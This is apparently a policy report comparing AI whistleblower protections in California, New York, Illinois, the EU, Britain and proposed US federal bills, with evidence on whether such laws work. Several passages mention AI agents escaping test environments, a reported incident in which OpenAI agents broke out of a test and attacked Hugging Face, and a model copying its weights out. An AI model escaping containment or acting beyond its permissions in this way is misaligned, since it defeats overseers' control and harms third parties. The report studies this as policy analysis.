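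California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair business practices law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the suit succeeds, the Attorney General will have shown that older laws can reach dangers outside SB 53's strict definitions. A worker's warning would then be more likely to lead to action, but the worker would not gain any more protection for giving it.

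### How the protections narrowed

SB 53 was originally broader. In July 2025, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as protecting both employees and contractors. Amendments in early September, less than four weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, removed contractors and replaced "an employee" with "a covered employee", as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The same amendments added actual harm to the definition of more types of critical safety incident and cut the maximum transparency fine from $10 million to $1 million.

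However, the final version extends the ban on retaliation to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, while the earlier version covered only large developers.

It is not clear who asked for each amendment. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson declined to name those involved. But Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had pressed Wiener's office about the harm insiders might do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought that if too many people had protection, more would use it unfairly.

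Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude contractors. SB 53 protects reports only to the government or inside the company, and it exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. A contractor who gave secrets to a newspaper would have had no protection under the broader version either. Companies have better reason to fear the burden of answering mistaken reports, but employees can make mistaken reports too.

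Defenders can also argue that the people closest to the risks will make the best-informed reports, which is probably true on average. But an engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice that a model has escaped its test environment, and may not trust a safety colleague to pass the warning on. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener argued more broadly that SB 53 turns companies' voluntary safety commitments into rules for all of them. That is a good argument for the first level of protection, since any employee may report a company that breaks those rules.

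Wiener also said SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports about safety practices that might not violate the law. The San Francisco Public Press correctly replied that such protection was not new. New York's law already provided it, as did laws for railway workers and for people who report unsafe care in California hospitals. None of these laws requires that a danger be expected to harm more than 50 people. SB 53 gave AI workers in California new protection, but it was narrower than what many other workers already had.

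### Which companies does SB 53 cover?

In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two companies that had publicly passed 10^26 operations, OpenAI and xAI, and thought only OpenAI counted as large. xAI has since become a subsidiary of SpaceX, and because the revenue test includes affiliates, xAI is probably now large too.

Anthropic is a less obvious case. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. But one model above that threshold is enough, even if it is unreleased or still in training. "Most" also implies that at least one released model was not below the threshold. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests that it considers itself covered.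 Its revenue is far above $500 million.

The act's transparency rules mostly apply to "frontier models", those above the threshold, but its whistleblower rules apply to any "foundation model", a general-purpose model of any size, made by a frontier developer. If Anthropic is covered because of one large model, a covered employee there could therefore also report a catastrophic risk from a Claude model trained with half the threshold amount.

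The count includes later training as well as the first run. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations at first and 4 × 10^25 more in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which it learns from rewards, passes the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Google and Meta have probably passed it too, but they rarely publish their figures. Outside estimates are an unreliable way to tell, since Kaplan wrote that those for Anthropic's models had typically been too high.

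The threshold will become a worse guide to danger as training becomes more efficient. Kaplan wrote that some models below it had advanced the frontier, so a new company could build a similarly capable model without passing the threshold. Its employees would have no right under SB 53 to report a catastrophic risk. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

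California's legislature does not appear to have changed the whistleblower rules in its 2026 session. The law firm Wiley's survey of the main bills, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), includes measures on AI auditors but no amendment to those rules. OpenAI had asked the state in August to extend SB 53 to models in training, but its proposal dealt with what companies must monitor and did not address who may report.

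### Has anyone used SB 53?

No retaliation claim under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Someone may have reported a danger without the public knowing, because the state keeps such reports out of public records. The Attorney General must begin publishing anonymised information about these reports in 2027.

The most relevant lawsuit concerns events before the act took effect. Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI who now leads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. Kim says xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders. The companies did not immediately comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*.

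The complaint shows how a worker can try to use a law that covers reports of legal violations to protect a warning about danger. It says that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was unsafe and that Kim warned its poor safeguards "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from promoting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. A court may ask whether he feared a particular violation or only predicted that something illegal would eventually happen.

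In a more specific allegation, reported in Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim says Ba misrepresented measurements of a coding model to avoid audits that EU law required. If true, this is much closer to ordinary wrongdoing. But section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local law, so reporting the evasion of a European rule might not be enough by itself to qualify for protection.

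The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026 could have tested SB 53 more directly. They probably count as covered employees because of the work they did. The act protects warnings to managers, which may include Korbak's warning about monitoring, and it lists a model evading its developer's control as one of the dangers it covers. Korbak would still have to show that he had reasonable cause to expect harm above the threshold, and that OpenAI fired him at least partly for saying so.

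### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the act does not need a whistleblower threshold like SB 53's because the state relies on section 740. Under the two New York laws, an employee or individual contractor could report a breach of the RAISE Act's duties or a substantial and specific danger outside them.

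Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Any whistleblower protection in it would add to the state's general Whistleblower Act. Since January 2025, that act has covered employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An AI worker in Chicago may therefore be freer to warn about a danger than one in San Francisco.

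### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group of people, including employees, contractors, job applicants, board members and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation for someone else's report. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Before then, the directive protected people who reported such breaches only if the problem also fell under another area of EU law, such as product safety or privacy.

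The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report inside the company or go straight to an authority. It also protects those who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger, while California's SB 53 does not protect public disclosure. An employer that punishes someone after they report must prove that it had another, justified reason. Employers cannot use an arbitration agreement to remove these rights.

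The directive protects reports of a danger only if the danger involves a breach of the law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may itself be a breach. The act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The main gap concerns models that a company keeps for its own use, because the act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Many of the employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 were worried about these models.

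Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to the EU's AI Office, which has opened a channel for whistleblowers. This would be a considerable risk for a Californian, because SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient and European law would rarely stop an American company from firing someone in San Francisco.

Unlike California's section 1102.5, Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 can protect workers who warn of a danger that breaks no law. The Act protects workers who reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest and that their information shows, among other things, a crime, a broken legal duty, or a present or future danger to anyone's health or safety. It covers agency staff and some contractors, but not people who are genuinely self-employed. The Act matters for AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

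In Britain, a worker can report to their employer or to a recipient on a government list, which includes members of Parliament and regulators for areas such as data protection and workplace safety. The country has no general AI regulator, so a researcher worried about a dangerous model may struggle to find an official with both the power and the expertise to act. Reports to the press must meet much stricter conditions.

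UK law is stronger on remedies than on who can receive a report. Compensation for being dismissed for whistleblowing has no upper limit, and workers are protected from their first day. Someone who applies within seven days of losing the job can also ask a tribunal to keep their pay going until the full hearing. A contract cannot take away the right to make a protected disclosure, so a researcher in London may warn a suitable regulator about a dangerous model even after signing an NDA.

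## What would the proposed US federal protections change?

Most US states do not protect workers who warn of an AI danger that breaks no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AIWPA), a bill in Congress, would set one rule for the whole country. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsor the House version, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

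### Who and what the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, including the contractors whom California's SB 53 left out. It defines an employer as almost anyone in business who pays a person for work. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum for revenue or computing power, so it would cover a ten-person start-up or a hospital that uses AI to read scans, as well as OpenAI.

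These workers could report an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. The technology must be at least comparable to the state of the art at the time. A badly protected server would qualify if it held the weights of a leading model, but not of a model several years out of date.

They could also report an "AI violation", which means either:

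- a breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed during it; or
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The Institute for Law and AI considers protection for people who report dangers the bill's most important feature, because it fills a large gap in existing law. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have experience with it. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling a newspaper in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. In her case, a federal appeals court held that the test depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how serious it would be. The government later had to give her the job back.

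The bill would protect a worker whose belief turns out to be wrong, as long as it was reasonable. Luskin describes the requirement as good faith in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, but the bill's text also requires the belief to be reasonable, so a sincere worker with no real grounds for concern would not qualify.

The worker could report inside the company to a supervisor, or to a colleague they reasonably believe can investigate or act. They could also report outside it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. This would remove the uncertainty SB 53 leaves about reports to Congress. The federal bill does not protect disclosures to journalists or independent safety groups.

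The proposed protections may not cover a report to the government's own AI experts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models by agreement with the companies. The center does not regulate them, so a court might decide it is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency. A worker who wanted to consult the center would be safer writing to a member of Congress as well.

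### From a complaint to a court

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under a procedure the bill borrows from a law for airline workers. That law gives them 90 days from the retaliation to file. The six-year limit that Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) refers to applies, in the bill's text, only to lawsuits, and nobody can sue without complaining to the department first. Someone who relied on the six years and waited four months could lose the claim.

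The burden of proof would be the same as in California. Under the airline procedure, if the department found reasonable cause to believe the worker, it could order the employer to take them back while the case continued. Courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury, unless the worker had caused the delay in bad faith.

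For example, an engineer fired on March 1 would have until May 30 to file a complaint. If they filed on the last day, they could not sue before late November. An engineer on an H-1B visa might have to leave the country by April 30, a month before the complaint deadline.

A worker who won their case would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal and expert fees. The department or court could add any other suitable remedy. The bill does not include a fine for the employer.

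No contract could take these rights away and, unlike under SB 53, an employer could not force the worker into arbitration first.

### A warning before the incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) ask whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw such a risk. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer builds the closed environments where the company tests its models, and realises that a model could get out of one and into other companies' systems. Before anything happens, the engineer writes to the US Justice Department, and the company fires them for it.

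| Law | Does it protect the engineer? | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Probably not | Is the company already breaking a law? |
| New York, section 740 | Probably, if the engineer works there | Does the danger threaten people's health or safety, and did the engineer try to alert the company first? |
| California, SB 53 | Possibly | Does the engineer's job count, and could a single incident cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage? |
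| AIWPA | Probably, if the company knew and did too little | Has the company failed to respond appropriately? |

Under section 1102.5, the engineer would need to report a violation of law. Hacking is a crime, but nobody has hacked anything and the company does not intend to. The engineer's best argument would be that the company is breaking SB 53. A large developer is already violating that law if its published safety framework promises to isolate models during tests and it has not done so. If the framework makes no such promise, the engineer probably has no claim under section 1102.5.

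In New York, protection would depend largely on which systems the model could reach. A hospital's network clearly affects people's health, but a break-in at a website for sharing AI models might only damage data and cost money, which may not be enough to qualify. The federal bill would help in such cases because it also covers dangers to national security.

Under SB 53, this engineer may be a covered employee, because building test environments is arguably part of managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A colleague who noticed the same flaw while working on the payment system would not be covered. To be protected, the engineer would also have to link the flaw to harm on the scale that SB 53 requires.

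The federal bill has no casualty threshold and applies regardless of the engineer's job. The difficulty is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that it would require the worker to show both that the danger exists and that the company's response was inadequate. An employer could then defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

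This criticism is partly overstated. The reasonable-belief standard applies to the whole definition of an AI violation, so the engineer would need good grounds for thinking the response inadequate, not proof. A bigger problem is that if the engineer writes to the Justice Department on the day they find the flaw, the company has not had a chance to respond, so there may be no failure to report. The bill allows workers to go straight to the government, but in a case like this they would have an incentive to tell a manager first. The engineer would have a strong claim if the manager then said that the test had to go ahead on schedule, but the result would be hard to predict if the manager postponed the test for a week and added a monitor.

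The engineer might avoid the problem by describing the flaw as an AI security vulnerability, because someone else might acquire the model's weights if it could copy them to an outside server. The definition of that term does not depend on how the company responds. But workers should not need a lawyer's skill to classify a flaw before they can safely report it. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase, so that a reasonable belief in the danger would be enough for protection.

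### What the bill leaves out

Supporters mostly want the bill to go further. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that he saw no great benefit to industry in the bill and that, at most, it could be criticized for not going far enough. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest federal proposal but identify three gaps.

The bill would stop a company from using an NDA against a worker who had made a protected report, but not from writing an NDA that frightens workers out of reporting. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, as evidence that even unenforceable NDAs have this effect.

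Under Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a company can already break the law just by imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the commission. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one with an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want a similar rule for AI. Such a rule would probably help, but the number of recent SEC cases suggests that many companies have been slow to comply with a rule adopted in 2011.

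The bill also omits people whom AI companies do not pay, such as academics who test models for free. It omits many professional evaluators too, because they work for someone else. If an employee of METR warned a regulator about an AI company and the company then ended METR's access to its models, the employee would have no claim against the company because their employer is METR. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

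Under that change, a company might let in fewer testers if it feared a lawsuit each time it ended someone's access for breaking the terms, which Sayidali and colleagues accept can be a fair reason. A clear exception for serious breaches would reduce this risk.

The last of the three gaps is that the bill does not mention shares. It forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which a court could read as covering a threat to cancel a former employee's shares, like the one Daniel Kokotajlo faced at OpenAI. But Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which the court held that stock options are not wages. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence naming the loss of equity as retaliation would remove the doubt.

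Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer who earned that amount, half of it in equity, were out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $557,000 if the court counted only salary and about $1.1 million if it also counted equity. The smaller award would only replace what the engineer would have earned that year.

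Gitau and colleagues identify other gaps in the bill. It does not list withdrawing a visa petition as retaliation. It covers breaches of federal law but not of state AI laws, so a report that a company had violated SB 53 would be protected only if it also revealed a federal violation, a security lapse or a danger the company had neglected. They also propose fines of up to 1% of an organisation's worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, compared with $10,000 under California's general whistleblower law.

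### The other federal bills and state law

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections in amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say this version adds contractors, but the 2025 bill already covers independent contractors. The amendment's main advantage is that Congress passes a defence bill every year, so anything in the final text is very likely to become law.

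The same month, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It includes whistleblower protections as well as transparency and auditing rules for advanced AI. Sayidali and colleagues consider it a step forward but have more reservations about it than about Grassley's bill.

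Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft because it covered so many subjects that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Most of the safety rules went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require developers to publish risk plans, report safety incidents and accept outside review. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier developer by the same computing threshold as SB 53. Grassley's bill would cover workers at smaller companies and at businesses that only use AI, but any whistleblower protection tied to that definition would leave them out.

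The bills also differ in how they would affect state law. Grassley's bill has no clause that overrides state protections, so a worker in New York would have both state and federal rights. The discussion draft would override state laws on how companies build AI models. This override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that AI safety advocates and labour groups were among the draft's critics.

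| State law | Likely effect of the House plan |
|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 and New York section 740 | Both should survive, because they apply to employers in general |
| SB 53's protection for warnings of catastrophic risk | At risk, because it applies only to AI developers |
| Safety duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Federal rules would replace them, according to Trahan's office |

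Losing the safety duties would also indirectly weaken section 1102.5, because employees could no longer use it to report breaches of those duties and would have to find a breach of the federal rules that replaced them. Obernolte sponsors both the House version of Grassley's bill and the FRONTIER Act. If both passed, workers could gain a stronger right to report but lose some of the state rules whose violation they might have reported.

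That plan may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte. SB 53's whistleblower rules would be more likely to survive under that version.

### The case against the bill

Whistleblower protection has unusually broad support in Washington. More than 30 senators from both parties belong to a caucus devoted to it, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*. Grassley announced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written in favour of the bill. Employers could still reasonably object to the bill's text.

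Some of the proposal's terms are vague. Nobody can be sure what an "appropriate" response to a new kind of AI risk would be, so a company might act carefully and still face a lawsuit. The definition of an AI violation is also broad because it includes any federal offence committed "during" the development or use of AI. For example, a company that failed to pay overtime to the people who label its training data would have broken federal wage law while developing AI, so a complaint about wages might count as an AI disclosure.

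Sayidali and colleagues reply that the danger standard has been part of federal law for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe. That answers the complaint about "substantial and specific danger", but not the complaints about unrelated offences or about "appropriately respond", a phrase their own analysis with Gitau criticises for the same vagueness. Congress could exclude unrelated offences by limiting the definition to violations that concern the AI system itself.

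Another objection is that the bill duplicates existing law. This is largely true in California for reports of federal violations, which section 1102.5 already covers, although the federal remedies are stronger. The bill adds much more for warnings about dangers and for workers in states with weaker laws. Even *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a briefing by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, refers to a growing gap in protections related to AI.

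Companies also worry about leaks, a concern they raised in California, according to one of SB 53's co-sponsors. The federal bill would let a worker describe a security flaw to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices may not know how to keep such details safe. But it protects only "lawful" acts, so it would not excuse a worker who stole files, and it does not protect someone who sends secrets to a newspaper. Removing individual members of Congress from the list of people workers can report to would make leaks less likely, but workers worried about a danger that no agency regulates would lose an important option.

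The cost of lawsuits is a more serious concern for small employers. A worker who expects to lose their job for poor performance could report a danger first and then claim retaliation. The employer would need clear and convincing evidence to defeat the claim, and might have to pay the worker's legal fees if it lost. Under the airline procedure, the Labor Department could award the employer at most $1,000 towards its own fees if the claim were frivolous. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation whenever punishment comes within 90 days of a report, which would make claims harder for the employer to defeat.

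The Institute for Law and AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes whistleblower laws as "minimally burdensome to industry". That is fair compared with licensing or compulsory testing, since a company that does not retaliate has no new duties under Grassley's bill. It is less accurate for a start-up that has to defend itself against a weak claim.

Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a similar law, suggests that workers do not win easily. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act. Many failed because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company, a gap that Congress later closed. The dismissals offer some reassurance to employers who fear weak claims, but they also show that reading a definition narrowly can defeat a law's purpose.

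### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these protections had become law by the start of December. The Senate had referred Grassley's bill to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a full debate and vote. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500. A single senator can block a bill under this procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains, so the failure is poor evidence of how many senators oppose Grassley's bill.

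The defence bill offered another chance to pass the protections. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to the full Senate on June 15. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists dozens of amendments that would "lie on the table", which means that senators had filed them and could call them up later, but the Senate had not agreed to them. On December 1, Lau and colleagues wrote that legislators were still pressing for additions to the final bill, above all limits on exports of AI chips to China.

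Obernolte said in September that the pieces of the discussion draft could be recombined for a House vote in December. By then, eleven of the bills had passed the science committee, but none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in another committee.

Grassley's bill, its House version, the FRONTIER Act and any unadopted amendment will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and start again in committee. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but they will have only 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Ending debate there usually takes 60 votes, so a new bill would still need some Republican support.

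## Do whistleblower protections and rewards work?

Grassley's bill copies an approach that Congress has already used for airline workers and the staff of listed companies, so those laws offer some guide to its likely effects. A whistleblower law can work by getting more people to report wrongdoing, reducing the harm they suffer for reporting it, or deterring companies from doing wrong. It can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another. For example, reports may double while employers punish everyone who makes one, and a law that deters wrongdoing may produce no reports at all.

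Researchers have found fairly good evidence that financial rewards bring in reports and reduce fraud, but much weaker evidence that laws against retaliation protect whistleblowers from harm.

### Thirty famous cases

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for lessons for AI in 30 whistleblower cases from 15 industries, dating from 1978 to 2020. They drew the cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the employer, the wrongdoing and the motives.

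The figures are ranges where the sources left a question open. For example, 17 of the 30 people certainly suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the retaliation rate is 57% to 67%.

The sample contains only well-known people whose reports eventually succeeded, which affects each of the main figures differently:

| Finding | Share of cases | How fame and success may distort it |
|---|---:|---|
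| Had a moral motive | At least 87% | Journalists may prefer sympathetic people, and someone who sells a confidential tip to a regulator rarely becomes famous |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% | Too high if punishment is what made the case news; too low if retaliation silenced other people before anyone heard of them |
| Sought anonymity | 13% | Probably too low, because people who stay anonymous seldom appear on lists of names |
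| Had a financial motive | 27% | Probably too low for places that offer rewards, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them |

The whistleblowers rarely had only moral motives, and at least a third also held a grudge. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case because people tend to describe their own motives kindly, but they could not correct for which whistleblowers became famous. The sample is also so small that, even if it represented all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation in 30 would be compatible with a true rate between about 39% and 73%.

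A more basic problem is that everyone in the sample spoke up. To learn what makes people report, researchers need to compare those who did with colleagues who knew the same facts and kept quiet. Beri and Baker looked for such colleagues but found too little information to publish.

Their data are more useful for showing how a report develops. Half of the 30 first went to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside it. A British study of whistleblowers found the same shift from internal to external reporting, so fame is probably not the cause. At least 43% feared retaliation before they reported, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act, a worry that a law against retaliation does not address.

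### How workers fare when they complain

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which uses the same airline-law procedure as Grassley's bill, has the best-documented record. *Unfulfilled Expectations*, a 2007 study by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined every decision from the act's first three years. The Labor Department's investigators resolved 361 complaints and found for the worker in 13, or 3.6%. The department's judges heard 93 appeals and found for the worker in six.

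Most of these workers lost before anyone had decided whether their employer had punished them for reporting. Investigators rejected two-thirds of the complaints on legal grounds, for example because the worker had reported a kind of fraud the law didn't cover or worked for a private subsidiary. Of the workers who lost at the investigation stage, 18% had missed the 90-day deadline, as had a third of those who lost before a judge. When judges did decide why the employer had acted, workers won 55.6% of the time, though there could only have been about ten such cases.

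OSHA's whistleblower investigations were also often poor. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program* describes an audit of investigations under Sarbanes-Oxley and two other laws in the year to October 2009. About 80% of them lacked at least one of the eight elements that auditors considered essential.

Formal victories have remained rare. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) counted 21 in the act's first nine years, against 1,211 dismissals. The table shows how cases ended in the 2018 to 2023 fiscal years, calculated from the figures of OSHA, the branch of the Labor Department that investigates them:

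| Outcome | Sarbanes-Oxley (803 cases) | Airline law (484 cases) | All whistleblower laws OSHA enforces (19,003 cases) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OSHA found for the worker | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Settled | 19% | 17% | 24% |
| Dismissed | 58% | 68% | 57% |
| Worker moved the case to federal court | 11% | 0% | 2% |
| Worker withdrew | 10% | 12% | 16% |

About a fifth of workers who filed complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley settled, so counting only formal victories makes the system look worse than it is. A settlement could mean a year's pay or only a neutral reference, and the figures do not show which. The share of complaints that end well for the worker has changed little. GAO, the federal audit office, found that it was 21% across all these laws in fiscal year 2007, nearly all through settlements. In the later period it was 25%.

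A low success rate does not prove that the law fails, because some complaints are weak, some workers with strong cases settle before they file, and the statistics do not count employers who decide against firing someone for fear of a claim. But an engineer deciding whether to report can fairly conclude that the Labor Department will probably not give them their job back.

### What the record implies for the federal AI bill

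Grassley's bill would avoid one of the problems that Moberly found, because its broad definition of an employer includes private subsidiaries. But it would repeat another by giving workers only 90 days to file a complaint. Congress doubled the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline from 90 days to 180 in 2010. The bill's deadline would be easy to change, but its definition of what a worker may report is harder to fix. Moberly found that officials read new and ambiguous terms narrowly, and required workers to be very precise about which law the employer had broken. If they treated "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger in the same way, many AI workers could lose their cases before anyone considered why they had been fired.

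Delay would also weaken the bill's protection. The average unfinished case was 151 days old in the 2025 fiscal year, according to OSHA's budget request for 2027. That was down from 187 days the year before, but still two and a half times as long as a worker on an H-1B visa usually has to find another employer. The law firm Conn Maciel Carey, in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that the programme's staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while it took on more cases.

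The budget request proposed moving 38 of those staff to a new civil rights office, which would handle every whistleblower law except the one on workplace safety. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* lists Sarbanes-Oxley among the laws that would move. AI complaints would presumably go to the same office.

### Does protection lead more people to report?

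Workers seem more willing to report problems when losing their job would hurt them less financially. The economists Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared US states as they changed their unemployment benefits, and found that employees made more workplace safety complaints to the government when benefits rose. This is indirect evidence for anti-retaliation laws, since unemployment benefits arrive within weeks and a legal remedy may take years. It suggests that protection has to be quick and dependable to persuade many people to report.

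Protection can also attract false reports. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory game in which participants played employees, employers and prosecutors. When employees could get protection just by stating a belief that the employer had done wrong, they made more true reports and more false ones. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent to wrongdoing. Stricter protection, which depended on the facts, reduced the problem.

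The laws for AI workers fall between these two designs, because a worker's belief must be reasonable but need not be correct. Participants in a game also risk much less than an engineer who accuses a real employer. Still, the result suggests that more reports do not necessarily lead to less wrongdoing, especially if nobody has time to check them.

### A share of the fine

Some regulators also pay for information. In 2010, Congress set up the best-known US programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and a similar one at the regulator for futures and other derivatives. According to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026), the SEC pays whistleblowers who volunteer original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money the government collects.

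Suppose a tip leads to a $20 million fine. If the company pays in full, the whistleblower gets between $2 million and $6 million. If the company goes bankrupt after paying $4 million, the award is between $400,000 and $1.2 million. If the fine were $900,000 instead, there would be no award.

Whether this is enough depends on what the whistleblower has to lose. An AI engineer who earns $557,000 a year, the median Gitau and colleagues cite for Anthropic, would lose about $1.1 million in two years out of work. An award of 20% of the $20 million fine would be $4 million, which would make up for the lost pay on average only if the engineer had at least a 28% chance of getting it.

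Few tips lead to an award. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports about 26,000 tips in the 2026 fiscal year and more than $158 million in awards to 65 people. That is about one recipient for every 400 tips, and a single award of more than $50 million made up about a third of the total. An insider with documents has a much better chance than this average, because many tips are worthless. Awards usually come years after the tip.

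How much money whistleblowers receive depends on how actively the regulator pursues cases. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, compared with $4.9 billion in 2023, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. Awards rose in 2026 from a low in 2025, but fewer and smaller cases now will probably leave less money for awards later.

### Effects on reporting and fraud

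The False Claims Act, which lets insiders sue companies that defraud the government and keep a share of the money recovered, provides some of the best evidence that rewards bring in reports. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and the Act therefore often applies, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

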